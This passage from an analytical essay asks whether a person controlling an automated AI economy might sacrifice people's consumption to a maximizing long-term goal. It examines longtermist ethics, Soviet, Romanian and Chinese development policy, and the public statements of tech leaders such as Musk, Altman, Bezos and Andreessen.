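The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer raised a historical objection in an essay republished by Common Dreams (2021). He wrote that Marx's vision of communism as the goal of history gave Lenin and Stalin a justification for their crimes, and that the Nazis thought a thousand-year Reich was sufficient reason to enslave and exterminate people. Singer drew on the critic Émile Torres, who had argued that longtermism can make present problems seem almost insignificant and justify doing almost anything to help humanity survive and spread into space.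 Torres's later New Statesman article, *Longtermism poses a real threat to humanity*, has a subheading warning that MacAskill's utopian visions "may end in violent upheaval".

Singer did not accuse any living longtermist of tolerating atrocities. But he added that Marx never contemplated a regime terrorizing people in his name either, so an idea's author cannot guarantee what its followers will do.

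The comparison has weaknesses. Campaigners against slavery also worked for a society that many of them would never see, so hope for a distant future doesn't reliably lead to crime. The Nazis murdered people they hated, whereas longtermists want to extend moral concern to more people. The Soviet case and longtermism share a narrower and more troubling problem. A planner who puts an immense value on a future goal can cite it to justify any present hardship, and nobody alive can check whether the goal was worth it. The objection therefore applies mainly to people with the power to impose hardship, and has little bearing on donors choosing between charities.

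Singer advised reducing extinction risk by means that also help people now. He wrote that if this is a decisive moment in history, helping people escape poverty and get an education is as likely to do good as almost anything else, and if it isn't, the help is still worthwhile. A 2022 article from the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, uses this argument to answer the charge of fanaticism, adding that building more just societies today may make future generations better able to deal with crises.

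Greaves and MacAskill think it unlikely that the best way to help people now is also the best way to help the far future, and cite a description of such agreement as "surprising and suspicious convergence". They may dismiss Singer's point too quickly for a society where humans do the work, but it weakens if machines do the work instead, as does Cowen's case for spending on health and schools. A controller who no longer needed educated citizens could agree with Singer about every earlier century and still conclude that, in her own, helping people now was no longer the best way to help the far future.

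### What longtermists accept

Most longtermists reject the conclusion of the numbered argument. Greaves and MacAskill confine their claim about duty to cases without serious constraints, and they don't assume that people should always do whatever produces the best outcome. MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) goes further, holding that harming people can be wrong even when it would produce the best result. In *The Precipice*, Ord warns readers never to treat high stakes as a reason to abandon integrity. So a person can care enormously about the future without thinking it permissible to starve anyone for its sake.

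Longtermists also appeal to moral uncertainty, the fact that nobody can be sure which moral theory is true. How much this protects the city depends on how one handles the uncertainty. Suppose the controller divides her credence between total utilitarianism and a view on which only living people matter. Supplying one person's power means losing 260 digital minds on the first view and saves one life on the second. If she multiplies each view's stakes by her credence in it, she will withhold the power whenever she thinks total utilitarianism more than about 0.4 per cent likely to be true. With this method, a very unlikely theory can determine her choice if its stakes are large enough, much as a very unlikely outcome can in fanatical reasoning.

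She could instead let each view direct a share of her resources proportional to her credence in it. If she thought it even 1 per cent likely that living people matter most, she would set aside 1 per cent of her wealth for them. If her wealth were on the scale of the Sun's output, that would be billions of times what they need. This method seems better suited to disagreements in which the numbers at stake are much larger on one side, but no agreed theory of moral uncertainty requires it. A maximizer will prefer the first method because it favours her project.

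Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible, and longtermism grew up largely within it. The clearest warning from inside the movement came from Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*, Karnofsky (2022) argued that maximizing one thing means putting everything else aside for it, which is a terrible idea unless you are sure you have chosen the right thing. He added that effective altruists cannot define or measure the good they try to maximize, and that they disagree deeply about it. Some think that the more people there are in the far future, the better, and others think nearly the opposite.

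Karnofsky believed that effective altruists mostly behaved well, but credited their ordinary decency and moderation rather than their ideas. They tended to take conventional jobs with an unusual purpose, give money away and otherwise live much like anyone else. He thought their honesty probably existed "more despite utilitarianism than because of it". He became less reassured after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent donor to the movement.

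### Rules without an outside check

A utilitarian can reply that anyone who calculates properly will see that lies, broken promises and cruelty backfire, and so will adopt firm rules against them. Karnofsky mostly agrees that such behaviour would be bad for almost any goal, but he doubts that the case for this will persuade everyone. He also thinks that spreading a goal can harm it even if pursuing it perfectly would not.

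Much of the usual case for such rules depends on how other people react. Someone who breaks promises loses allies, and someone who starves a city provokes resistance. A controller whose machines do the work and the fighting has little to fear from either, so if she kept a rule only because it benefited her, she would drop it when it stopped doing so. Some effective altruists, including Karnofsky, are drawn to unusual decision theories under which people should act as they would want others who reason like them to act. Such a theory might give her a reason to keep her promises to people who can't retaliate. But it is controversial, and she could decide that it doesn't apply to her because nobody else is in a position like hers.

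The argument from human error holds up better. People tend to find reasons for what they already want, and a controller with no critics has nobody to correct her. She therefore has especially strong reason to distrust a calculation that justifies other people's hunger for the sake of her own project. But she must apply this distrust herself, and she may believe that her AI advisers have removed the errors. If they share her goals, they may only help her make a more sophisticated version of the same mistake.

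A rule she accepts for its own sake would hold in all these cases. Karnofsky says he would be uncomfortable with a conclusion in favour of dishonesty even if the reasoning seemed good, because he thinks honesty is good in itself as well as useful. A controller who felt this way about letting people freeze would keep the heating on without asking what else the power could be used for.

Even a movement of decent people can't guarantee that such a person would be in charge. Karnofsky imagines a community in which 80 per cent of utilitarians think their theory supports integrity and 20 per cent think it doesn't, and he expects the minority to seriously damage everyone's trust. In a community, the majority can at least expose the minority or refuse to work with them. But if a randomly chosen member became an AI controller, there would be a one-in-five chance that she belonged to the minority,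 and the other members might be unable to stop her.

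## What happened when states put building or greatness before consumption?

Governments that few people could overrule have already had to choose between heating homes and building power plants. Historians have studied the Soviet Union's choice most closely and still disagree about what it achieved.

### The Soviet Union from 1928

In 1928, 87 per cent of Soviet workers farmed but produced only 48 per cent of the country's output, according to *New Russian Economic History* (Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich, 2022), a survey of recent research. The average worker outside farming therefore produced about seven times as much as the average farmer. If output per worker had stayed the same in each sector, moving a tenth of all workers off the land would have raised total output by 34 per cent. But those workers would have needed factories and machines, which the state had little money to build.

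The economist Preobrazhenskii (1926), in *On the Economics of Industrialization*, argued that the state should build up industry with resources from outside its own enterprises, which in a farming country meant mostly from peasants. State industry was still too weak to grow on its own profits, and he thought that getting through this period quickly was "a question of life or death". Harrison (1985), in *Primary Accumulation in the Soviet Transition*, quotes his general rule that the poorer a country is when it turns socialist, the more it must take from producers outside the state sector.

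According to the historian Wendy Goldman, Preobrazhenskii wanted planned, non-coercive transfers. He also set a limit on the pace, because workers now ruled and could not treat their own health and labour as capitalists had. That limit protected workers because they were supposed to be in charge, which peasants could not claim.

Stalin (1928) made a similar case to the party's leaders on 9 July. He said that Britain had industrialized with wealth from its colonies and Germany with an indemnity from France, but that the Soviet Union would not plunder other countries and did not want loans that gave foreigners a hold over it. The money therefore had to come from its own workers and peasants. Peasants paid high prices for manufactured goods and received low prices for grain, which he called "something in the nature of a 'tribute'". He promised to reduce it every year and end it within several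 years, and claimed that peasants' living standards were rising.

His stated aim was therefore to build an industry that would eventually make everyone better off. Khanin (2022) also traces the targets of the first five-year plan to the Soviet Union's economic and military backwardness and to its leaders' conviction that war with hostile states was inevitable.

The Soviet government soon turned from low grain prices to force. It drove peasants into collective farms, which had to deliver grain at prices the state set. It deported about 2.5 million kulaks, the better-off peasants who resisted, including some from western regions it acquired later. Between 5 million and 10.8 million people died in the famine of 1932 and 1933. Ukraine lost the most people, and Kazakhstan lost the largest share of its population.

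The economic historian Robert Allen estimates in *A Reassessment of the Soviet Industrial Revolution* that the Soviet Union had 2,022 calories per person per day in 1932, compared with 2,030 in 1929, when there was no famine. He concludes that people starved because of state policy on distributing food.

### Did the sacrifice pay?

Allen is nevertheless the best-known defender of the Soviet economic record. In *Farm to Factory* (2003), he ranks the Soviet Union among the most successful developing economies of the twentieth century. He also rejects the standard view that consumption fell in the 1930s. In *The Standard of Living in the Soviet Union, 1928–1940*, he estimates that consumption per head rose by 27 per cent between 1928 and 1937, and that all of the gain went to people who lived in cities or moved to them.

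Allen also finds that wages fell in most urban jobs. This can be consistent with his estimate because average consumption can rise when villagers move to cities, even if urban consumption falls. For example, if 80 of every 100 people live in villages and consume 100 units each, while the other 20 live in cities and consume 220 each, the average is 124. If 20 villagers then move to the cities and urban consumption falls by a tenth, to 198, the average rises to about 139. The people who moved consume nearly twice as much as before, the original city dwellers consume less, and the remaining villagers consume the same amount.

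Other historians doubt that consumption rose at all. Abram Bergson and Janet Chapman, who did the pioneering work, found that it fell and did not return to its 1928 level until the late 1940s or early 1950s. R. W. Davies and colleagues dispute Allen's estimates of how much farm produce was left for people to eat. Soviet household budget surveys suggest that the farming population ate 20 per cent fewer calories in 1937 than in the mid-1920s. Even on Allen's figures, peasants who stayed on the land did not get the better life that Stalin had promised.

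Allen simulated the economy with a model inspired by Feldman's to find out which policies produced the growth. He first assumed that firms hired a worker only if her output covered her wage, and that investment followed the pattern of the 1920s, which favoured consumer goods. He then added the Soviet policies one at a time.

| Policy added to the model | Output in 1939 (1928 = 100) | Gain from this step |
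|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | |
| Machine-making receives 23 per cent of new machinery instead of 7 | 144 | 21% |
| Factories hire to meet output targets, even at a loss | 173 | 20% |
| Collective farms make compulsory deliveries | 181 | 5% |

Actual output reached 172 on the same scale. In the simulation, investment and hiring account for nearly all the growth. Collectivization adds 5 per cent to output and makes consumption per head lower than it would otherwise have been.

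Anton Cheremukhin, Mikhail Golosov, Sergei Guriev and Aleh Tsyvinski judged Stalin's industrialization much less favourably in *The Industrialization and Economic Development of Russia* (2017). They agree with Allen that growth came mainly from moving workers and capital from farms to factories. But they find that productivity under Stalin fell below its Tsarist trend, by 10 per cent in farming and 7 per cent in manufacturing. These losses offset the gains, so output roughly followed its Tsarist trend. They argue that monopoly had been the main obstacle to industry under the Tsars, and that the economy would have done much better if monopoly had been removed without Stalin's other policies.

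In an earlier version of the work, they considered what would have happened if the government had kept the New Economic Policy of the 1920s, which let peasants sell their grain on a market. The result depends on how fast productivity would have grown. At 0.5 per cent a year, the Tsarist rate, Stalin's economy starts behind but overtakes the alternative by the end of the 1930s. At 2 per cent, the Japanese rate of the time, the economy does much better under the New Economic Policy. They judge that people would have been better off under that policy in both cases. Guriev also co-wrote the survey by Zhuravskaya and colleagues, so its conclusion that Soviet growth did not beat the alternatives is partly his own.

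A newer estimate supports Allen on output. *Was Stalin Necessary?* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compares output per person with several estimates of what might have happened otherwise. With 1928 set at 100, Russia reached about 204 in 1940, compared with an estimated 146 (likely range 126 to 171) if the New Economic Policy had continued. The lead is weaker for the Soviet Union as a whole, which beats his middling comparisons but not his most demanding ones. He warns that several of his methods reproduce Russia's growth before 1928 poorly, and he doesn't conclude that Stalin's route was the only possible one. Even a clear lead in output would not show that people lived better.

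Archival evidence cannot settle how the Soviet economy would have grown under other policies, but the two sides nearly agree about collectivization. Allen thinks that industry would have grown almost as fast without it, and Cheremukhin and his co-authors think that the country would have been better off. Even by Allen's figures, collectivization added about a twentieth to output, and it led to millions of deaths.

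Living standards improved substantially after Stalin died in 1953, 25 years after he had promised relief within a number of years. But according to the encyclopedia article *Economic Growth, Soviet*, private consumption always took a smaller share of output than in most non-socialist countries. Soviet output per head rose from around 20 per cent of the American level in 1928 to about 30 per cent in 1990.

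### Romania in the 1980s

By the 1980s, Romania had already built its factories, and its ruler, Nicolae Ceaușescu, wanted independence from foreign lenders. The country had borrowed heavily in the 1970s and owed about $10 billion by 1981. Ceaușescu decided to repay all of it within the decade.

To earn money, Romania's government exported food and fuel and limited what people could use at home. It rationed bread, sugar, cooking oil and meat, cut heating and electricity, and reduced television to about two hours a day. Over the same years it was building an immense palace in Bucharest, and it demolished a large part of the old city and moved tens of thousands of people out of their homes to make room.

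Nobody has a full count of the harm this did to people. In 1989 about 27 of every thousand Romanian babies died before their first birthday, against about 16 in neighbouring Hungary. Part of that gap comes from Ceaușescu's abortion ban, which led to many unwanted births, so cold and poor food explain only some of it.

In the spring of 1989, Ceaușescu announced that the debt was gone, but the shortages continued. That December, protests spread from Timișoara to Bucharest, the army changed sides, and soldiers shot him and his wife on Christmas Day. More than a thousand people died in the revolution. The new government quickly stopped exporting food and restored the heating.

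### China today

Mao's government took grain from peasants to pay for industry, and tens of millions of people starved after it launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958. China has since become rich enough that people now argue about how much of its output households should receive.

Households consumed 41 per cent of China's output in 2023, according to the Asia Society, against 69 per cent in the United States. Investment rose from 28 per cent of output in 2001 to 44 per cent in 2014, and is still 40 per cent. Real consumer spending has nevertheless grown by 9 per cent a year, against 2 per cent in the United States, and most Chinese households live far better than they used to. Even so, if consumption took 48 per cent of the same output instead of 41, they would have about a sixth more to spend.

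The evidence that Xi Jinping objects to consumption on principle comes mainly from Wei (2023), *Party priorities complicate plans to revive China's economy*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted in the Indian newspaper Mint. People familiar with decisions in Beijing told Wei that Xi had deep philosophical objections to Western-style growth driven by consumption, which he saw as wasteful and at odds with his goal of making China a leading industrial and technological power. They also gave a more ordinary reason, his concern about China's heavy debts. These sources are anonymous, and outsiders can't check how accurately they reported his views.

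In an essay for The Wire China, the analyst Yanmei Xie finds a similar outlook in Xi's public policy. She describes him as a "Marxist developmentalist", someone who thinks that productive power drives history and that the state must build it up. On this view, people are workers before they are consumers, and they should be able to spend more because they earn more, not because the state gives them money.

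Xie applies this to the 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature approved in March 2026. The plan calls domestic demand a "strategic cornerstone", but gives far more prominence to upgrading old industries such as metals and textiles and to building new ones, including quantum computing, fusion energy and robots. It aims to raise consumption mainly by increasing employment and pay, with little of the welfare spending that foreign economists have long recommended. Xie also points out that recent stimulus has paid factories to replace their equipment and given consumers vouchers to trade in old goods, so even the help to households supports manufacturers.

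Xi's published statements make it harder to attribute China's low consumption share to a belief that consumption is waste. He has called in Qiushi, the party's main theoretical journal, for domestic demand, and consumption in particular, to become the main force behind growth. The party's annual economic conference put household consumption at the top of its agenda in December 2024, and the government published an action plan for consumption three months later. China's planning agency argued in a Qiushi essay that national security required strong consumer demand, because the country would have to rely on its home market in "extreme circumstances".

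Asia Society's analysts can explain much of China's low consumption share without reference to ideology. Chinese workers receive about as large a share of output in wages as Americans do. But households keep most of their savings in bank deposits, and the state holds deposit rates down, which gives state-owned firms cheap credit. Households therefore receive only 61 per cent of output as income. They also save about a third of that income, partly because they expect to pay for health care, schooling and old age themselves.

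Asia Society thinks genuine rebalancing would raise household income to nearly 70 per cent of output. If people still saved a third of that income, consumption would rise only from 41 to about 47 per cent. To reach the American share, people would also have to save far less.

Officials and state-owned firms stand to lose from a shift toward consumption. Local governments would have to move money from building projects to social transfers, state-owned firms would have to pay larger dividends instead of building new capacity, and growth would fall to 2 or 3 per cent a year for a time. Even a leader who had no objection to consumption might resist the shift for these reasons. Asia Society says that raising deposit rates would probably be the fastest remedy, but that policymakers do not support it. Their lack of support is consistent with Wei's report, but also with a wish to protect state firms.

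Economic trouble may soften the policy. Debt outside the financial sector has reached 292 per cent of output, returns on new credit have fallen, and other countries are raising barriers against Chinese exports. Asia Society expects consumption to reach 46 to 48 per cent of output within five years, and expects the government to waver whenever growth drops below 3 per cent. Xie calls the expected shift to consumer-led growth "a fantasy".

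### Grass, hunger and dolls

Other leaders have praised sacrifice without running an economy around it. In 1965 Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, then Pakistan's foreign minister, said that if India built a nuclear bomb, Pakistanis would eat grass or go hungry to get one too. Pakistan tested a bomb in 1998, two weeks after India carried out new tests. Its governments kept the programme secret, so how much hardship it caused ordinary people is unknown. Bhutto wanted to match a rival, and his remark doesn't imply that hunger would have been worthwhile if India had stopped.

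In September 2023, President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi of Egypt told Egyptians that if progress required going without food and drink, they should go without. Annual inflation was about 38 per cent that month, while the government was building a new capital in the desert. The remark did not lead to rationing, but Egyptians lost purchasing power because prices rose faster than wages. The new capital was only one of several causes. Pressure on the government's finances eased in early 2024, when the United Arab Emirates agreed to invest $35 billion and the International Monetary Fund enlarged its loan. A few months later, the government quadrupled the price of subsidized bread.

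In the United States, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in March 2025 that access to cheap goods was not the essence of the American dream. At the end of April, after putting a 145 per cent tariff on most Chinese goods, President Trump said that children might have two dolls instead of 30, and that the dolls might cost a couple of dollars more. Both men defended the tariffs as a way to bring back industry and reduce dependence on China. Importers and shoppers paid the tariffs, but Trump cut the highest rate to 30 per cent after about a month. Bessent also said that the dream consisted of prosperity, mobility and security, so his remark was compatible with wanting people to prosper. Of the four leaders, only Sisi explicitly ranked progress above eating.

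### Ideology, rivals and staying in power

Fear of rivals explains a good deal of Soviet industrialization. The danger was real, as Germany's invasion in 1941 showed, and a country that expects war has reason to make steel before shoes. But fear explains the investment much better than the famine. If Allen is right that compulsory deliveries added only 5 per cent to output, the state could have built most of the same factories without them. Collective farms gave the state direct control over grain and over peasants who might have resisted it, so the wish to hold power fits collectivization better than fear of rivals does.

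In China, fear of rivals and the wish for control reinforce each other. According to Asia Society, China's leaders see competition in technology as a struggle for survival, and raising consumption would mean letting households decide how to spend money that the state now directs. Either motive would produce high investment even if leaders did not think consumption was bad.

The wish to stay in power explains Ceaușescu's choices much less well. Eibl and Hertog's account of oil states predicts that a threatened ruler will spend money on people's welfare, but Ceaușescu kept Romanians cold and hungry until they overthrew him. He may have underestimated the danger, since he had a large secret police and few advisers willing to contradict him. After Romania had repaid its debt, he no longer had his official reason for the shortages. The palace is the clearest sign that he valued monuments for their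 own sake, although it accounted for only part of what people went without.

Ideology is the hardest motive to measure, because leaders tend to describe whatever they need in the language of their beliefs. Its strongest influence was probably on what they counted as productive. Soviet planners saw machines that make machines as the key to everything else, and Chinese planners, according to Xie, prefer spending on training and sport to other services because it makes people better workers. Ideology also helped leaders ask for sacrifices without seeming selfish, and the subordinates who carried out their orders could tell themselves that they were serving the future.

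None of these leaders clearly had the linear, overriding goal of a true maximizer. Preobrazhenskii accepted a limit to protect workers' health, and Stalin promised that the tribute would end. Xi wants consumption to grow, even if only to serve industry and security. Their stated goals could be satisfied, or at least had an end point. But a leader nobody could overrule could move that end point, and Soviet peasants waited decades for the reward Stalin had described as a few years away.

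### States that needed workers

The comparison with an AI controller is weakest on labour, because all of these governments needed their people to work. Soviet growth came from moving villagers into factories, where they had to be fed enough to work. The state was so short of labour that in 1940 it made absence from work and changing jobs without permission criminal offences. Courts convicted more than 13 million people under these and later wartime rules. A controller whose machines did the work would not have this reason to feed people or to force them into factories.

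Scarcity also made the choice harsher in 1928 than it would be for someone who controlled an economy that doubled every year or two. Nearly half of Soviet output came from farms, so a government that wanted to build quickly, and had ruled out colonies and foreign loans, could hardly avoid taking something from peasants. The controller of the fast-growing economy would get far more from its growth than she could ever take from the population. Most of the Soviet suffering came from a poor state trying to build quickly, and a rich controller would be in less of a hurry.

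The Romanian palace is a closer comparison, because no war or famine forced Ceaușescu to build it. He could spend on it while people went cold because few officials dared to object. But unlike a controller with automated weapons, he still depended on soldiers, and he fell within days once they stopped obeying him.

China's present policy may be the most relevant case, and it involves no cruelty. The Wire China essay describes a state that wants households to consume more, but almost entirely out of what they earn. While factories need workers, households receive part of every gain in output. If robots took over the work, the same policy would leave most households with little or nothing, even if no leader had ever considered their consumption a waste.

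## Who with power over AI holds such views today, and how strongly?

A few people direct the companies trying to build an economy that runs without workers. They have stated their views on space, growth and national strength publicly, and some of those views sound like a maximizer's. Many of these statements also help to sell shares or win contracts, so how these people have used their power is often better evidence of what they want.

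### Musk's mission and his pay

Elon Musk runs a rocket company, a maker of humanoid robots and an AI developer, and he describes them all as serving one goal. In February 2026 his rocket company, SpaceX, took over his AI company, xAI, in a deal that valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion (Fortune, 2026). SpaceX sold shares to the public in June. Its prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), gives the company's mission as making life multiplanetary, understanding the universe and working to "extend the light of consciousness to the stars". The company also hopes for a "perpetually expanding" civilization that reaches Kardashev Type II status, meaning that it uses its star's entire energy output. Someone who meant this literally would consider any amount of energy below the Sun's full output too little, and might want more even after reaching it.

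SpaceX's board has tied Musk's pay to these aims. In January 2026 it granted him one billion shares in 15 equal parts. He earns each part only if SpaceX's market value reaches a set level, from $500 billion for the first to $7.5 trillion for the last, and Mars has a permanent colony of at least a million people. In March the board granted him 302.1 million more shares in 12 parts. To earn those, SpaceX must reach a market value of $1.065 trillion to $6.565 trillion, depending on the part, and build data centres off Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of compute a year. If that figure means electrical power, the data centres would use about five times as much power as humanity does now, and more than the 82 terawatts that would give everyone alive ten kilowatts. They would run on sunlight that nobody on Earth receives, though people on Earth would have to make the first hardware.

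At the expected price of $135 a share, SpaceX was worth about $1.75 trillion, above the first three targets for the larger award, but Musk gets none of the award's shares without a colony. The award doesn't show whether he wants the colony or the money, since it gives him a reason to pursue both. Fortune suggests the board may have designed it partly to excite investors, and notes that SpaceX gave no date for the colony. Traders on the prediction market Kalshi put the chance of SpaceX sending anyone to Mars by 2030 at less than 20 per cent.

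Musk can vote all 1.3 billion of these shares before he earns them, and they carry about a fifth of SpaceX's votes. He would have firm control even without them. He held 85.1 per cent of the votes before the offering and expected to hold between 82.4 and 84.4 per cent after it, depending on how the shares are counted. Removing him as chief executive or chairman requires the approval of a class of shares of which he owns 93.6 per cent. He is therefore almost entirely free to act within SpaceX, though he still needs customers, lenders and governments. Fortune reports that a fifth of the company's revenue in 2025 came from the US federal government.

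So far, SpaceX has invested far more in AI than in Mars. In the first three months of 2026, it put $7.7 billion of its $10.1 billion in capital spending into AI and $1.1 billion into its space business. It also spent about $930 million on research for Starship, the rocket that is supposed to carry settlers. It lost money overall, and City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk's long-term ambitions* reports that the company has no plans to pay dividends in the foreseeable future. Reinvesting everything is consistent with a maximizing ideology, but many fast-growing companies do it too.

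### What Musk promises everyone else

Musk does not ask people to consume less. In July 2026 he predicted to The Economist that within ten years robots would create such abundance that money would lose its meaning. In Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026), the promise is that everyone will have what they need or want, at least in economies that embrace AI. The Economist's *Elon Musk's vision of the future* reports that he wants governments to send people cheques as a "universal high income" and says he is willing to pay trillions in tax. He also told The Economist that his real mission had always been to preserve human consciousness into the far future, and that Mars was just a means to it.

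Musk argues that a Mars colony able to survive without supplies from Earth would keep civilization going after an asteroid strike or a nuclear war, and that people need something exciting to look forward to. In a 2021 documentary he said that more than 99 per cent of the economy should go to solving problems on Earth, and perhaps 1 per cent or less to extending life beyond it. A person with a linear, overriding goal would not offer to stop at 1 per cent. This is the best evidence that Musk's goal leaves room for other things, though he said it before he controlled an AI company.

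His language has since become more absolute. In December 2026 he told a podcast by the American magazine Tablet that everything he did was meant to maximize the future "light cone" of human consciousness, the region of space and time it could ever reach. *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, is an abridged translation of the interview. He thinks that consciousness must either expand or shrink until it dies out. This is close to Bostrom's goal of using the whole cosmic endowment, except that Musk specifies human consciousness. He recalled that Larry Page, a founder of Google, had called him a "speciesist" for insisting that people must survive alongside machines, and said this quarrel led him to help found OpenAI.

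In the same interview, Musk described his ideal future as the one in Iain Banks's Culture novels, where superintelligent machines look after people and help them to flourish. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most* reports a more practical reason for keeping people around: they have proved resilient on Earth and could be a safeguard if digital minds turned out to be fragile. That reason would lose its force once the machines had proved reliable, but his fondness for the Culture would still be a reason to keep people.

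Musk has not explained who would guarantee this plenty. He told the biographer Walter Isaacson in October 2026, in an interview that 虎嗅网 translated, that ordinary money would stop working once robots produced enough, and that value would again be measured in physical quantities such as energy and mass. He also doubted that people could keep final control over superintelligence. If he is right about money, a government cheque will feed someone only if the owners of the robots choose to honour it. Musk seems to believe that there will be so much of everything that nobody will have to choose between the project and the people, but someone who wants the whole light cone would always have more to build with those resources.

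### Mars, vaccines and foreign aid

Bill Gates has argued with Musk about this choice. According to Isaacson's 2023 biography, Gates visited a Tesla factory in 2022 to talk about philanthropy and climate change. He found Musk's reasoning about Mars bizarre, and Musk was angry that Gates had bet against Tesla's shares. Gates told the BBC in 2023 that going to Mars was expensive and that measles vaccines could save a life for about $1,000. At that price, the $3 billion SpaceX spent developing Starship in 2025 would save three million lives, though the cost per life would rise long before the money ran out, because the easiest children to reach would already be vaccinated. Musk answers such criticism by saying that his companies are themselves philanthropy, since electric cars and a second home for civilization benefit everyone.

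A person who accepts Bostrom's figures could defend Musk's side of the argument, but only if a Mars colony lowered existential risk. Ord and other longtermists doubt it would lower the risk much, since a hostile AI or a determined enemy could follow people to Mars. Shelters on Earth would also be far cheaper.

The dispute became much more serious in 2025, when Musk led DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project. DOGE helped dismantle the US Agency for International Development, which had paid for vaccines, HIV drugs and food aid. A modelling study in The Lancet estimated that the cuts could lead to about 14 million extra deaths by 2030 if they continued, though other donors may fill part of the gap. Gates accused Musk of killing the world's poorest children. Musk called him a liar and denied that the cuts had killed anyone.

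This is a real case of a very rich man helping to withhold cheap necessities. The agency handled well under 1 per cent of federal spending. Musk said that it was corrupt and that the government was going bankrupt, but he never said that the money should go to Mars. A few weeks later, talking mostly about immigration, he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that people should care about others, but that empathy for individuals must not lead to "civilizational suicide". Even so, a controller who thought of the city of a million people in this way might let it go cold for the sake of civilization as a whole. *Elon Musk Admits He Made a Huge Mistake With DOGE* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he said he had "got carried away, frankly" with the project.

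Musk's record on hunger is also mixed. In 2021 the head of the UN's World Food Programme said $6 billion could help 42 million people at risk of famine. Musk offered to sell Tesla shares if the agency could show exactly how the money would solve world hunger. It published a plan, but the following February it said he had given it nothing. In November 2021 he had given $5.7 billion in shares to charity, mostly to his own foundation, which has since repeatedly given away less than US tax law requires. His doubts about the plan were not unreasonable, since it would have relieved hunger for only a year.

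The philosopher of religion Mary-Jane Rubenstein, whose book *Astrotopia* compares the corporate space race to a dangerous religion, worries less about SpaceX's distant goal than about how the company operates in pursuing it. She told Nautilus that talk of saving humanity tends to obscure what companies are doing now. Her criticism doesn't depend on whether Musk is sincere, because a grand purpose can be used to excuse present harm even if the person who announces it mainly wants to run a successful company.

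### Altman on the cost of raising a person

When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, visited India in February 2026, an interviewer asked him about the energy and water that AI uses, amid growing opposition to data centres. Altman replied that it also takes a lot of energy "to train a human", about 20 years of life and all the food eaten in that time, and that evolution had needed some 100 billion people before that. He thought the fair comparison was between a trained model and a grown person answering the same question, and that AI was probably already more efficient. Many people took his remarks as contempt for human life. Altman also said that total energy use was a fair concern and that the world should move quickly to nuclear, wind and solar power.

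His comparison can be checked roughly. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 20 years of food comes to about 17,500 kilowatt-hours. Outside estimates put the electricity OpenAI used to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, at around 50 million kilowatt-hours, which equals 20 years of food for about 3,000 people. Altman put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours in 2025, which a human body uses in 12 seconds, so a person who needs a minute to answer does use more energy than ChatGPT.

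The calculation makes sense only if the purpose of feeding people is to get answers from them. Most people think that human lives are worth the food they require, whatever those people produce. Altman was defending his company against a complaint about energy, and he did not propose feeding anyone less. But a controller who cared only about the amount of intelligence in the world would make the same comparison and conclude that raising people was an inefficient use of energy.

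Sam Altman's proposals for sharing wealth are strong evidence that he does not regard present human consumption as waste. In a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*, he suggested taxing large companies and land at 2.5 per cent a year and paying the proceeds to every American adult, which he thought might come to $13,500 a year within a decade. He also helped to fund an experiment that gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. However, OpenAI has a commercial interest in obtaining as much electricity as it can, and its success would increase demand for power that households also use.

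### A trillion people

Jeff Bezos, who founded Amazon and the rocket company Blue Origin, would like a trillion people to live in the solar system, about 120 times the present population. He says there would then be a thousand Mozarts and a thousand Einsteins alive at any time. He wants most of them to live in huge rotating space stations, heavy industry to move to space, and Earth to be kept mainly for homes and parks.

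Bezos's main argument for expanding into space starts from consumption, though his views can sound like total utilitarianism. He said in a 2019 speech that if energy use kept growing by 3 per cent a year, people would have to cover the whole Earth with solar panels within about 200 years, and would then have to choose between rationing on Earth and growth in space. He wants to expand so that his great-grandchildren can use more energy than he does, which is nearly the opposite of treating consumption as waste.

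Bezos's spending is closer to the pattern that should worry people. He said in 2018 that space travel was the only way he could see to deploy so much wealth, and that he was selling about $1 billion of Amazon shares a year to pay for Blue Origin. Forethought predicts this of someone whose ordinary wants are satisfied but who has one want that is not. He has since found other uses for his wealth, pledging $10 billion to climate and nature projects and smaller sums to help homeless families. In 2025 he became joint head of an AI company for engineering and manufacturing, which brings him closer to the machinery that a controller would need.

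### Growth and the nation

Effective accelerationism is an online movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who now runs a chip company, started it in 2022 with a few anonymous friends. They argued that the universe favours systems that capture and use more energy, that civilization should therefore keep climbing the Kardashev scale, and that biological life deserves no special loyalty. This is about as plain a statement of a linear goal as anyone has made, and the last claim overlaps with the wish to see machines replace humanity. But Verdon has little power, and many people who put "e/acc" beside their names online probably meant only that they disliked regulation.

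The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm manages more than $90 billion, is much more influential. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) he listed Verdon's pseudonym among the movement's "patron saints" and called for increasing intelligence and energy together without limit. He thinks Earth could easily support 50 billion people, but he wants them all to consume far more. He proposes to raise everyone to the energy use of rich countries and then multiply it by a thousand. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that inventors keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create, and the rest goes to other people.

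The manifesto's passage on welfare bears most on the unheated city. Andreessen objects to a universal basic income on paternalist grounds, writing that it would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state" when they are meant to be useful and proud. He believes technology will never make workers unnecessary, so he doesn't think his position denies anyone a living. If he is wrong about jobs but keeps his view of welfare, that view would leave many people with neither wages nor payments. Investors in AI also have a clear interest in low taxes and light regulation, and the manifesto serves that interest.

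Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir, is closer to the national-greatness tradition. In *The Technological Republic* (2025), he and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska argue that Silicon Valley grew out of military research and then forgot its debt to the country, and that its engineers worked on photo-sharing apps, online advertising and food delivery while the state's technology fell behind. They see this as a failure of national purpose and want engineers to build AI weapons and public services instead.

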